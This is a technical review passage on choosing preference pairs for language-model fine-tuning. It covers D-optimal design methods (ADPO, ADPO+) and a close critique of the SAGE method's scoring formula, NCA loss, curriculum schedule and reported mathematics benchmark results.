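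At each step, the method adds the pair that raises the determinant most. This favours pairs with p near 0.5, but also pairs whose features differ from those already chosen, so a boundary pair that repeats earlier choices ranks low. One version, ADPO, requests a label after each choice, while the other, ADPO+, uses all the existing labels to estimate the parameters before it selects any pairs.

Kveton and colleagues first tested both on simulated preferences derived from image datasets, with 65,536 pairs and a policy that fits their assumption exactly. On the CIFAR-10 images, ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 pairs to get its largest log-odds error as low as uniform sampling did with 32,768. ADPO+ also needed less than half as many pairs to match the best result of an earlier design that leaves out p(1 − p) and considers only the features, but ADPO+ had the advantage of access to every label first.

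They then trained two language models, Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Phi-3, on pairs from 5,000 prompts. ADPO+ clearly produced the best margins and likelihoods, but the methods differed less consistently in accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly. Kveton and colleagues suspect that many pairs contained responses of similar quality and therefore lay close to the boundary, where a small change in the model can reverse the ranking.

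The theory is less well supported for these models than for the simulations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that optimal designs often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how well these approximations work for deep networks.

D-optimal design also reduces uncertainty in places where it may not matter. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, note that a learner who only needs to know which answer is better can ignore a wide confidence interval for the margin if it lies entirely above zero, but not a narrow one that includes zero. Their methods therefore consider the interval's position as well as its width, which directs queries toward near-ties even more strongly.

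A single label on a near-tie gives little information about that pair. If the true margin is 0.1, an annotator picks the better answer only 52.5% of the time. Near the boundary, the standard error of a margin estimated from n labels is about 2/√n, so reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 400 labels on that one pair. Near-ties can still be informative because pairs share parameters, so information from labels on many related pairs accumulates.

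### Buying labels and using existing ones

A buyer must value a label before seeing it, but someone with a finished preference dataset can see which labels contradict the policy. Suppose the policy assigns a 95% probability to A being better than B. The label has little expected value to a buyer because it will probably confirm the policy's prediction, and the expected squared weight on ∇m is 0.0475. If the label is already in the dataset and favours B, the squared weight is 0.90, which is 19 times as large. If it favours A, the squared weight is only 0.0025.

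A buyer who considers only p therefore ranks pairs by p(1 − p), which puts boundary pairs at the top. Someone who already has the labels and wants large gradients can instead rank by (1 − p)², where p is now the confidence in the recorded preference. This ranking puts confident errors first and boundary pairs in the middle.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) presents a practical algorithm that collects human labels only for pairs where the model's uncertainty passes a threshold, and trains on the model's own predictions for the rest. This saves annotation, but if the model is confidently wrong about a pair, the algorithm collects no human label that could correct it.

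Boundary pairs can still be useful when the labels are known. ADPO+ favours pairs with p near 0.5 because it uses the labels to estimate the parameters, and its selection then doesn't depend on whether any particular label was surprising. Its goal is to find a small subset that leads to nearly the same final policy as the full dataset, and high curvature around that policy makes the estimate more precise. SAGE instead chooses pairs for the next stretch of training, during which high curvature limits how large a step can safely be.

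The two methods also calculate p at different times. ADPO+ calculates it after fitting all the labels, when a value near 0.5 probably indicates a near-tie or conflicting preferences. SAGE calculates it during training, when the same value may only mean that the policy hasn't learned the pair yet.

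## How does SAGE choose pairs during training?

Wu and colleagues argue that a pair's usefulness changes as the policy learns, so they score pairs with the current policy. Scoring the whole dataset before every step would take too long, so SAGE divides it into candidate pools before training. During training, it scores one pool at a time and trains only on the pairs with the highest scores.

### The pairs

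Wu and colleagues started from 3,000 preference pairs that Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Light-R1*, had built to train a 32-billion-parameter mathematical reasoning model. The chosen responses are correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. For the rejected responses, Wen and colleagues sampled solutions with wrong final answers from their own model after supervised fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues removed repeated problems and pairs whose two responses ended in the same answer, which left 1,659 pairs.

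To get more pairs, they sampled 5,000 other problems that already had correct solutions from Light-R1's fine-tuning data. They ran DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model, on these problems and kept the 2,475 attempts that ended in a wrong answer. The final dataset has 4,134 pairs, 60% of which contain a newly generated rejected response.

Wu and colleagues say that the new pairs have the same distribution as the old ones. This is doubtful because the old rejected responses came from a model about twenty times larger, and models of such different sizes may make different mistakes. In the code-generation experiments of *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, changing only the source of the rejected responses moved the success rate by several percentage points. SAGE and its baselines use the same dataset, so the new pairs don't obviously favour SAGE, but the results may not carry over to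 the original Light-R1 pairs.

The policies are Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned the largest one for five epochs on 76,000 Light-R1 solutions, the same data they sampled the 5,000 problems from. That policy had therefore already trained on the correct solutions in more than half of the preference pairs.

### Easy, medium and hard pairs

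DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose language model, then gave every pair two labels. The first is preference clarity, which is high if the rejected solution is obviously flawed, medium if it is plausible but has noticeable errors, and low if it takes deep analysis to refute. The second is a quality score from 1 to 5 for how coherent and thorough the rejected reasoning is, despite its wrong conclusion.

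| Group | Rule | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | High clarity and a quality score of 1 or 2 | 2,674 |
| Medium | Medium clarity and a quality score of 2 or 3 | 1,046 |
| Hard | All remaining pairs | 414 |

The labels describe the rejected solution rather than the problem, so an olympiad problem with an incoherent rejected solution counts as easy. DeepSeek-V3's prompt also identified the correct solution, so the labels don't measure how hard the error would be to find without that information.

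"Hard" is a misleading name for the last group. Of its 414 pairs, 344 have high clarity, which means the rejected solution has an obvious flaw but reads as fairly coherent reasoning. Only 59 pairs in the whole dataset have low clarity.

In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues report that they checked by hand all 59 low-clarity pairs, 20% of the medium-clarity pairs and 10% of the high-clarity pairs. They agreed with DeepSeek-V3's labels in 96% of cases, which leaves about 23 disagreements among some 570 pairs. The overall rate doesn't show how many of the disagreements involved low-clarity pairs, and 23 errors would matter much more in that small group than among the others. Labelling the dataset cost about $3.

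### The pools and their schedule

SAGE divides training into K intervals and the dataset into K pools of equal size, with no pair in more than one pool. The share of each difficulty group in pool k follows a straight line:

share(k) = start + (end − start) · k/K

The table also gives the fraction of each pool that SAGE keeps, on the assumption that it falls in a straight line too.

| Point in the schedule | Easy | Medium | Hard | Kept |
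|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| One quarter | 77.5% | 17.5% | 5% | 85% |
| Halfway | 65% | 25% | 10% | 70% |
| Three quarters | 52.5% | 32.5% | 15% | 55% |
| End | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% |

The schedule averages 65% easy, 25% medium and 10% hard pairs, close to the dataset's 64.7%, 25.3% and 10.0%. The two have to match this closely because the pools together contain every pair exactly once. A schedule that averaged 20% hard pairs would need about 830 of them, twice as many as the dataset contains. The schedule therefore mainly changes the order in which pairs come up for selection, without giving hard pairs a larger share overall.

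SAGE keeps nearly all pairs while the pools are mostly easy and discards more than half once the hard pairs arrive, which puts hard pairs at a slight disadvantage. If scores were unrelated to difficulty, a hard pair would have a 60% chance of being selected and an easy pair a 74% chance. The pairs SAGE trained on would then be 69% easy, 23% medium and 9% hard. For hard pairs to keep their share, they must score better than the easy pairs in the same pool.

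The published algorithm shows one pass through the pools, but the settings specify three epochs. If SAGE repeats this pass each epoch, the mix returns to mostly easy pairs twice during training, and a pair that SAGE drops in one epoch can come back in the next.

### The training loss

SAGE trains on the selected pairs with NCA, which treats the two responses in a pair separately. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives NCA from a task in which a classifier must tell whether a response came from the reference model or from an ideal policy, with both equally likely. If the trained policy replaces the ideal one and β is 1, the probability that the response came from the policy is σ(r), where r is the implicit reward.

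For a preference pair with implicit rewards r_w (chosen) and r_l (rejected), the loss is

L = −log σ(r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_l)

The first term pushes the chosen response's reward up. The other two push both rewards down at half strength. The slope of the loss with respect to r_w is

dL/dr_w = 1.5 σ(r_w) − 1

This is zero when σ(r_w) is 2/3, at a reward of about 0.69. NCA raises the chosen response's reward until it reaches that value and lowers it if it goes higher. At the β of 0.1 that Wu and colleagues use, a reward of 0.69 is a gain of about 7 in the log-probability of the whole response.

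DPO has no such target. Suppose training has made both responses in a pair less probable, so that r_w is −4 and r_l is −9. The margin is 5, so under DPO the pair is saturated, with a gradient weight of 0.007. Under NCA, the slope for the chosen response is −0.97, close to the strongest upward push possible. A pair that DPO would barely use can therefore have a large effect on a policy trained with NCA.

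Chen, He and colleagues expected this to help most in mathematics and programming, where the chosen response is often the correct answer and shouldn't become less probable. They fine-tuned Mixtral-8×7B on correct answers, then trained it on preference pairs for reasoning tasks. Preference training with DPO lowered the fine-tuned model's average score on eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9.

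In the first version of the SAGE paper, Wu and colleagues give an NCA formula that differs from the original. For prompts with more than two responses, Chen, He and colleagues weight each response's upward term by a softmax of the rewards recorded in the dataset, so that better answers get a stronger push. Wu and colleagues instead define these weights by the policy's own implicit rewards. Taken literally, their formula gives the same loss if the preferred and rejected responses are swapped, so it contains no information about which one was preferred. The upward and downward pushes would cancel exactly at the first step, and training would never start. The formula is almost certainly a slip in notation, and the runs presumably used the original loss.

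The paper also states that NCA reduces to the structure of DPO when there are two responses and all the weight is on the preferred one. In the original derivation, this holds for a related loss, InfoNCA. NCA for pairs still differs from DPO, as the example with rewards of −4 and −9 shows.

### Why the baselines changed their name

The first version of the SAGE paper, from February 2026, names NCA as the loss in its algorithm but labels its two baselines "DPO (Full)" and "DPO (Random)". The revised version calls them "NCA (Full)" and "NCA (Random)". If the baselines had used DPO, an advantage for SAGE could have come from the loss rather than the choice of pairs.

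Only the label appears to have changed, because the results are nearly the same in both versions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first version reports average accuracies of 36.0% for the full dataset and 35.4% for the random subset, from one run each. The revised version reports 36.1% and 35.3%, averaged over five runs.

The original label probably reflects common usage, in which "DPO" can mean a training stage or the software for it. Wen and colleagues call the last stage of Light-R1 "DPO" although it uses the NCA loss, and SAGE reuses that stage's learning rate, batch size and software. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* also lists NCA as a loss that users can select.

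### The score

To score a pool, SAGE runs one forward pass on each pair and calculates a confidence for each response: p_w = σ(r_w) for the chosen one and p_l = σ(−r_l) for the rejected one. Both start at 0.5 and rise as the policy makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. They differ from the p in the DPO formulas, which depends on both responses.

The score is based on Newton's method, which uses curvature to set the length of a step. If the loss curve has slope g and curvature h, the method takes a step of length g/h, which should lower the loss by about g²/(2h). A step of this length on a pair with a large g²/h should therefore lower the loss a lot.

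For a model with billions of parameters, the exact calculation would require inverting the Hessian. Wu and colleagues avoid this by treating each response's implicit reward as if training could adjust it directly. If the loss on a response is −log p, the slope has size 1 − p and the curvature is p(1 − p). The score of a pair is then

s = (1/L) · [ (1 − p_w)² / (p_w(1 − p_w) + ε) + (1 − p_l)² / (p_l(1 − p_l) + ε) ]

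Here L is the total number of tokens in the two responses, and ε is a small constant that keeps the denominators away from zero. Wu and colleagues divide by length because long responses tend to accumulate larger rewards, and they divide by curvature to rank boundary pairs lower.

This score simplifies the improvement it estimates in two ways. It leaves out how strongly the parameters affect each reward, and it uses −log p as the whole loss on a response, although NCA has a second term that pushes the chosen response's reward down. The table compares the slope implied by the score for the chosen response with the slope of the actual loss. A negative slope means that training raises the reward.

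| Reward of the chosen response | Slope assumed by the score | Slope of the NCA loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.88 | −0.82 |
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.69 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.12 | +0.32 |

The score and NCA agree well when the policy has moved away from the chosen response, which is the case Wu and colleagues care about most. They disagree about responses the policy has already learned. At a reward of 2, the score counts the chosen response as nearly learned, but NCA pushes down the response's probability more strongly than it pushed it up at the start of training.

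### One pool of 400 pairs

SAGE refreshes the pool every 25 steps and trains on 16 pairs per step, so it uses 400 pairs between refreshes if it keeps every pair. Suppose the dataset is divided into roughly ten pools of about this size and training has reached the sixth.

By the schedule, this pool contains 240 easy, 112 medium and 48 hard pairs, and SAGE keeps 64% of it. The program runs all 400 pairs through the policy and scores them. Four of them might look like this, with ε small enough to ignore:

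| Pair | r_w | r_l | p_w | p_l | Tokens | Score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the policy has moved the wrong way | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 8,000 | 0.55 |
| B: the policy has not moved | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8,000 | 0.25 |
| C: the policy has learned the preference | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 8,000 | 0.06 |
| D: as C, with shorter responses | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1,600 | 0.31 |

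The program sorts the 400 pairs by score and keeps the top 256. If the pair in 256th place has a score of 0.20, the program keeps A, B and D and drops C. D ranks above B only because it is short.

The score has no influence after this cut. The NCA loss determines how much each selected pair affects the update, whether it ranked 1st or 256th. The pair ranked 257th is left out, however close its score was.

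The 256 pairs fill 16 batches. Training for the full 25 steps before the next refresh would require repeating some pairs or starting from a pool of 625. The scores stay fixed between refreshes, even though the policy changes with every batch.

By the earlier compute estimates, this pool takes 400 + 768 = 1,168 units, barely less than the 1,200 for training on all 400 pairs. The case for SAGE therefore depends on whether training on the 256 selected pairs improves the policy more than training on all 400.

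The ranking has no effect on the first pool, because SAGE keeps every pair in it. Every confidence is 0.5 at that point, so each pair's score is 2/L and the scores differ only because of length.

### What "on-policy" means here

Wu and colleagues call their selection "on-policy", a term that usually describes training on responses the current policy has generated. They mean only that the current policy scores existing pairs, and SAGE generates no new responses during training. The revised paper places SAGE before methods such as GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy learns from answers it generates.

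Wen and colleagues call their Light-R1 data "semi-on-policy" because the rejected responses came from the model they were about to train. They had previously used fully on-policy pairs extensively, but found that correct solutions from a much stronger model worked better for difficult mathematics.

In SAGE's experiments, models other than the policy wrote both responses in each pair. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the correct solutions, and either Light-R1's 32-billion-parameter model or DeepScaleR wrote the wrong ones. A high score can show that training has made another model's mistake more probable than it was under the reference model. The policy might still almost never make that mistake itself, because a long solution can become many times more probable and remain very unlikely.

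## Does the stability score pick different pairs than the loss would?

Wu and colleagues divide the squared gradient by the curvature to rank boundary pairs lower. But if each pair had only one margin, this division would not change the ranking, and SAGE would keep the same pairs as a rule that kept those with the highest loss. The actual score can rank pairs differently than the loss does because it sums over two responses and divides by their length.

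### What the Newton decrement measures

Newton's method approximates the loss near the current parameters with a quadratic function that has the same slope and curvature there, then steps to the lowest point of that function. The square of the Newton decrement is

∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

where H is the Hessian. Half of this number is the drop from the current point to the lowest point of the quadratic function. With a single variable of slope g and curvature h, the squared decrement is g²/h, the ratio behind SAGE's score. A high curvature lowers the predicted gain because the slope soon flattens out.

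*Lecture 14* (2026), from a convex optimization course at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), calls this prediction "only a model-based certificate" without further assumptions. It can be far off for confident errors. The DPO loss cannot fall below zero, but at any margin below about −0.9, the predicted drop is larger than the entire loss. At a margin of −3, for example, the loss is 3.05 and the predicted drop is 10.0, and the Newton step would take the margin to about 18.

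The decrement also requires the loss to curve upward in every direction, which a neural network doesn't guarantee. Wu and colleagues avoid this by treating each response's implicit reward as the variable, because the loss's curvature in that variable, p(1 − p), is always positive.

### With one margin, the ranking stays the same

For a pair with margin m, the slope has size 1 − p and the curvature is p(1 − p), so

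g²/h = (1 − p)² / [p(1 − p)] = (1 − p)/p = e^(−m)

The squared gradient contains two factors of 1 − p, and dividing it by the curvature cancels one of them. The resulting ratio falls steadily as the margin rises, with no dip at the boundary.

| Margin m | Gradient weight | Loss | Curvature | Squared gradient ÷ curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 3.05 | 0.045 | 20.1 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 1.31 | 0.197 | 2.72 |
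| 0 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.31 | 0.197 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

SAGE adds a small constant ε to the curvature, but this doesn't change the order either. If q = 1 − p is the gradient weight, the ratio becomes

q² / [q(1 − q) + ε]

By the quotient rule, the numerator of its derivative with respect to q is

2q(q − q² + ε) − q²(1 − 2q) = q² + 2qε

This is positive for every q between 0 and 1, and the denominator of the derivative is a square, so the ratio always rises with q. The loss, −log(1 − q), also rises with q, so the ratio, the gradient weight and the loss rank any set of pairs identically. This result follows from the published formula, but Wu and colleagues do not report it.

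Dividing by curvature would therefore not filter out any additional pairs. Suppose SAGE keeps 256 pairs from a pool of 400, and 100 have negative margins. It keeps those 100 and fills the other 156 places with the pairs that have the smallest positive margins, including all the pairs just above the boundary. SAGE would drop a boundary pair only if at least 256 pairs had lower margins.

The division does spread the scores further apart. When the margin falls from 0 to −3, the gradient weight less than doubles and the loss grows 4.4-fold, but the ratio grows twentyfold. This spread has no effect when the program ranks pairs by one margin and cuts the list, but it matters once the program combines the ratio with something else.

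### Adding up two responses

SAGE calculates the ratio separately for the chosen response, with implicit reward r_w, and the rejected response, with implicit reward r_l. Without ε and length, the sum simplifies to

S = e^(−r_w) + e^(r_l)

The derivation of the score treats the loss on each response as −log p. If we add up these two logistic losses, we get

−log p_w − log p_l = log(1 + S + e^(−m))

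where m is the DPO margin, r_w − r_l. The summed loss thus ranks pairs by S + e^(−m), and the score ranks them by S alone. They can disagree only when the pair with the smaller S has the lower margin.

Pairs A and B in the next table are such a case. The table leaves out ε and length. Its last column gives the NCA loss, which SAGE trains on.

| Pair | r_w | r_l | DPO margin | Score (S) | Summed logistic loss | Summed squared gradient | NCA loss |
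|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both responses have become less probable | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 0.79 | 2.25 |
| B: both have moved the wrong way | −0.7 | 0.9 | −1.6 | 4.5 | 2.34 | 0.95 | 1.93 |
| New: the policy has not moved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| Learned: both have moved far the right way | 3.0 | −3.0 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 1.60 |

The score ranks A above B, while the summed logistic loss and the summed squared gradient rank B first. The chosen response supplies 98% of A's score, because the exponential makes one large error count for more than two moderate ones. Including ε would reverse this order only if ε exceeded about 0.4, and the largest possible curvature is 0.25.

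Ranking A above B counts as avoiding boundary pairs if p is computed for each response, but not if it is computed from the DPO margin. Each response in A has a curvature of 0.10, compared with 0.22 and 0.21 for the responses in B, so the division lowers the rank of the more uncertain responses. By the DPO margin, however, A is the boundary pair and B is misranked.

Looking at each response separately fits the training loss better, because the NCA loss of Chen, He and colleagues would strongly push the probability of A's chosen response back up.

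The NCA loss also ranks A above B, so a rule that kept the pairs with the highest training loss would make the same choice without dividing by curvature. It would choose differently between the learned pair and the new pair. The learned pair has the higher NCA loss, because NCA penalizes a chosen response whose reward has risen too far, but its score is only a twentieth of the new pair's. NCA also gives the rejected response half the weight, whereas SAGE's score weights errors on both responses equally. Pairs with rewards of (−2, 0) and (0, 2) therefore have the same score, 8.4, but NCA losses of 2.54 and 2.10.

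### Dividing by length

SAGE divides S by the total number of tokens, L. At the first step, S is 2 for every pair, so the shortest pairs rank first. This is harmless only because SAGE keeps the whole first pool.

Length strongly affects the ranking until the rewards move well away from zero. If all rewards lie between −0.25 and 0.25, S lies between 1.56 and 2.57. A pair more than 1.65 times as long as another then ranks below it, even if the policy has learned the shorter pair and is getting the longer one wrong. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the same happens when the length ratio is above 7.4. In the DPO run that Qu and colleagues measured, the typical margin was about 0.03 over the first 83 steps. If a SAGE run moved as slowly, it would refresh its pool three times in that period and rank pairs almost entirely by length.

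Long responses accumulate larger rewards, which dividing by L should offset. But because the rewards enter the score through an exponential, the division corrects too much when they are small and too little when they are large. Suppose the policy drifts the wrong way at a constant rate, so that the chosen response loses 0.25 of reward per 1,000 tokens and the rejected one gains the same amount.

| Tokens in each response | S | Score × 1,000 |
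|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 1.28 |
| 4,000 | 5.4 | 0.68 |
| 16,000 | 109 | 3.41 |

The policy is making the same error per token in all three pairs, but the pair of medium length ranks last.

Dividing by curvature also makes length matter less in ranking confident errors. A pair with rewards of (−3, 3) has a summed squared gradient 3.6 times that of a new pair, so ranking by squared gradient per token places it below any new pair less than 1/3.6 of its length. Its S is 20 times as large, so S places it below only new pairs less than 1/20 of its length. The curvature term can therefore keep some long confident errors in training that a gradient rule would drop in favour of short new pairs. This benefit comes from offsetting the length term and doesn't require boundary pairs to be unstable.

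### What the experiments found

In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues compare SAGE with training on the full dataset and on a size-matched random subset, but not with selection by loss. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SAGE averaged 37.46% across eight mathematics tests, about two percentage points more than training on the random subset.

More than half of this gap comes from two small tests, AIME24 with 30 problems and AMC23 with 40. On both, Wu and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. SAGE solved two more problems than the random subset on AIME24 and one more on AMC23, and these three problems account for about 1.15 points of the gap. The other six tests account for about 0.89 points.

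Comparing the stability score with a rule that kept the pairs with the highest NCA loss would still not isolate the effect of dividing by curvature, because the two differ in other ways. The rule would have no length term, would give the rejected response less weight and could favour pairs the model has already learned.

Wu and colleagues' ablation study, which removed parts of SAGE one at a time, gives more direct evidence about the curvature term. The table shows how many percentage points the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost on four tests.

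| What they removed | GSM8K | MATH500 | Minerva | Gaokao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gradient term | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| The curvature term | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| The whole selection by score | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

If SAGE's score had used one margin and no length term, removing the curvature could not have changed which pairs it kept. The drops of 2.9 points on Minerva and Gaokao must therefore come from the sum over two responses, the interaction with length, or variation between runs.

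Removing the gradient term is a stricter test of the claim about boundary pairs. Taken literally, the remaining score is the sum of 1/(h + ε) over the two responses, divided by length. It is lowest when both rewards are zero and rises as either reward moves in either direction, so among pairs of equal length it does rank untouched pairs last. But it gives a response that the policy has learned thoroughly the same value as an equally confident error. This version still did slightly better on all four tests than the version without curvature, which could mean that avoiding uncertain responses has some value, though the differences are at most 0.7 points.

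Removing only the curvature term lowered scores about as much as removing the whole selection. If these figures are reliable, ranking by squared gradient per token was no better than choosing pairs at random. Without the curvature term, the method scored 17.3% on Minerva and 47.5% on Gaokao, below the random subset's 19.1% and 48.6% in the first version of the paper. Ranking by squared gradient may have picked poor pairs, for instance by giving short ones too much priority.

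Chance could also produce much of this pattern. A drop of 2.9 points is about 8 of Minerva's 272 problems, or 11 of Gaokao's 395. Each accuracy score on these tests has a standard error of about 2.5 points from the sample of problems alone. Testing every version on the same problems removes some of that error from the comparison, but training runs also vary with the random seed.

A set of controls could separate the remaining explanations. They would use the same pools, the same share of kept pairs and several seeds, and change only the ranking:

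- **Shortest pairs first.** If this does as well as SAGE, length explains the gain.
- **Summed logistic loss divided by length.** If this does as well, the curvature term adds nothing useful.
- **S without the division by length.** This shows how much the sum over two responses contributes by itself.

Another check takes even less compute because it requires no training. The program could take one saved policy, rank the same pool by the score and by loss per token, and count how many pairs both rules select. If 250 of the 256 selected pairs were the same, curvature could hardly explain a difference of several points.

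### What an independent measure of stability would need

In the single-margin formula, the gradient and curvature are both computed from p, so the curvature adds no new information about the pair. With respect to the model's parameters, a pair's curvature also depends on the length of ∇m, the gradient of the margin. One can derive the Newton decrement for this case by treating the margin as locally linear, which makes its second derivative zero.

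The pair's gradient then has size g‖∇m‖, and its Hessian is h∇m∇mᵀ. This matrix has no inverse, because the loss is flat in every direction at right angles to ∇m. The standard remedy is to add a constant λ to every diagonal entry, as TTIC does for logistic regression. Multiplying ∇m by the resulting matrix gives

(h∇m∇mᵀ + λI)∇m = (h‖∇m‖² + λ)∇m

so the inverse simply divides ∇m by h‖∇m‖² + λ. The squared decrement is therefore

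g²‖∇m‖² / (h‖∇m‖² + λ)

As λ approaches zero, ‖∇m‖² cancels and the expression returns to g²/h, which equals e^(−m). When λ is very large, the expression ranks pairs by their squared gradient norm. For values of λ in between, the ranking depends on both the margin and ‖∇m‖.

Dividing the top and bottom by ‖∇m‖² gives g² / (h + λ/‖∇m‖²), which has the same form as the ratio in SAGE's score. SAGE uses a constant ε in place of λ/‖∇m‖², which amounts to treating the margin gradient as having the same length for every pair.

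Measuring ‖∇m‖ would bring in new information, but this formula still wouldn't penalize instability. It rises with ‖∇m‖ even though a longer margin gradient means higher curvature, because a Newton step shortens itself where the curvature is high. Ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size η doesn't. Its predicted gain from a step on one pair is

η g²‖∇m‖² (1 − ½ η h‖∇m‖²)

The second factor does penalize curvature. Suppose η‖∇m‖² is 8 for a boundary pair and 2 for a pair with a margin of 1. The predicted gain is then zero for the boundary pair and 0.12 for the other. SAGE's ratio reverses this ranking, scoring the boundary pair 1.00 and the other 0.37.

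Computing ‖∇m‖ exactly requires a backward pass, so scoring a pair would take 3 units of computation, as much as training on it. Dropping pairs would then save no computation.

The number of tokens, L, is a crude substitute for ‖∇m‖² that needs no extra computation. If the gradients of individual tokens point in largely unrelated directions, ‖∇m‖² grows roughly in proportion to L, and dividing the score by L penalizes pairs with high parameter-space curvature. The length correction that Wu and colleagues added might then do more for stability than the term they call curvature. Measuring the parameter-space curvature of individual pairs could test this, because it should then rise with L among pairs with similar p.

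## Does SAGE make training converge faster?

In the abstract of the first SAGE paper, Wu and colleagues claimed that the method significantly accelerates convergence. In the revised abstract, they drop this claim and say instead that SAGE improves accuracy and produces "substantially smoother optimization trajectories".

Whether training with SAGE is faster than training on the full dataset depends on the measure. SAGE takes fewer steps and backpropagates fewer tokens, but it takes about as long. It also ends with a slightly higher score, which counts as faster training only in a loose sense.

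### Final accuracy

Wu and colleagues ran the eight mathematics tests on the three Qwen2.5 models and on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a newer and much stronger model. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The second baseline is a size-matched random subset.

| Model | Full data | Random subset | SAGE | SAGE's gain over full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 36.03 | 35.43 | 37.46 | 1.43 |
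| Qwen2.5, 3B | 46.00 | 43.90 | 47.65 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 56.64 | 54.01 | 59.04 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.83 | 69.99 | 71.80 | 0.97 |

SAGE has the highest average with every model. The random subset has the lowest, 0.6 to 2.6 points behind the full dataset, so dropping pairs at random reduced accuracy.

The average gives every benchmark the same weight, although CollegeMath has 2,818 problems and AIME24 only 30. One AIME24 problem moves the average as much as 94 CollegeMath problems. With the 7B model, about 1.76 of the 2.40 points that SAGE gains over the full dataset come from AIME24 and AMC23, where it solves roughly five more of the 70 problems. The remaining 0.64 points come from the other six benchmarks, which have almost 6,000 problems and improve by less than one point on average.

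Scores on such small tests vary widely from run to run. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of the share of problems solved at the first attempt ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points, with the most variation on AIME24 and AMC23. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

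Wu and colleagues use eight attempts per problem on these two tests to reduce the variance, but counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds can increase it. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight, so the outcome is less predictable than with a single attempt.

Wu and colleagues also used the same eight benchmarks to choose the starting point for the 7B runs, picking the fine-tuned checkpoint with the best average score. All three methods started from this checkpoint, so the choice doesn't obviously favour SAGE. The fine-tuning had lowered the model's score on the Minerva benchmark from 37.1% to 28.3%, a far larger change than SAGE's average gain.

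### Five runs of the smallest model

Each result in the table of four models comes from a single training run. For the revised paper, Wu and colleagues repeated the 1.5B experiments with five random seeds, which changed the data order and pool sampling. The next table gives the mean and standard deviation for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Problems | Full data | Random subset | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
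| GSM8K | 1,319 | 74.6 ± 0.5 | 73.4 ± 0.7 | 74.9 ± 0.4 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 56.0 ± 0.8 | 55.9 ± 1.0 | 57.1 ± 0.9 |
| Minerva | 272 | 19.3 ± 1.2 | 18.7 ± 1.5 | 20.1 ± 1.0 |
| Gaokao | 395 | 47.5 ± 1.1 | 48.0 ± 1.4 | 50.0 ± 1.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 20.2 ± 0.9 | 19.8 ± 1.1 | 21.3 ± 0.7 |
| CollegeMath | 2,818 | 38.1 ± 0.4 | 37.9 ± 0.5 | 38.2 ± 0.5 |
| AIME24 | 30 | 9.3 ± 2.8 | 4.7 ± 3.8 | 10.0 ± 2.6 |
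| AMC23 | 40 | 23.5 ± 2.9 | 24.0 ± 4.5 | 27.0 ± 3.1 |
| Average | | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 35.3 ± 0.8 | 37.3 ± 0.6 |

SAGE averaged 37.3%, compared with 36.1% for training on the full dataset. A paired t-test, which compares the two methods seed by seed, gave a p-value of about 0.008. If the methods were equally good, a difference at least this clear would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. An unpaired test on the published means and standard deviations gave about 0.01, so the result doesn't depend on how the runs were matched.

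SAGE's lead over the full dataset doesn't depend on the two small tests, AIME24 and AMC23, either. They contribute about four fifths of the variance in the overall average, if scores on different benchmarks vary independently. Without them, the lead is 1.0 point, but the standard deviation of the average falls from 0.6 to about 0.35, so the case for SAGE at this size is stronger. Gaokao, a set of Chinese college entrance exam problems, contributes the most to the remaining lead, while CollegeMath, the largest test, shows almost no difference.

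There is no such study for the larger models. If their averages vary as much as those of the 1.5B model, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.85 points. SAGE's gain over full data is then nearly three standard deviations at 7B, about two at 3B and just over one for Qwen3-4B. Wu and colleagues point out that the gains are consistent across all four models. If SAGE made no difference, it would still beat the full dataset on all four models about one time in 16.

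### Steps and backpropagated tokens

Training on the full dataset of 4,134 pairs for three epochs, with 16 pairs per step, takes about 775 steps. SAGE takes about 540 if it keeps an average of 70% of the pairs. Its final model is also more accurate, at least at 1.5B, so SAGE matches full-data training in about 30% fewer steps.

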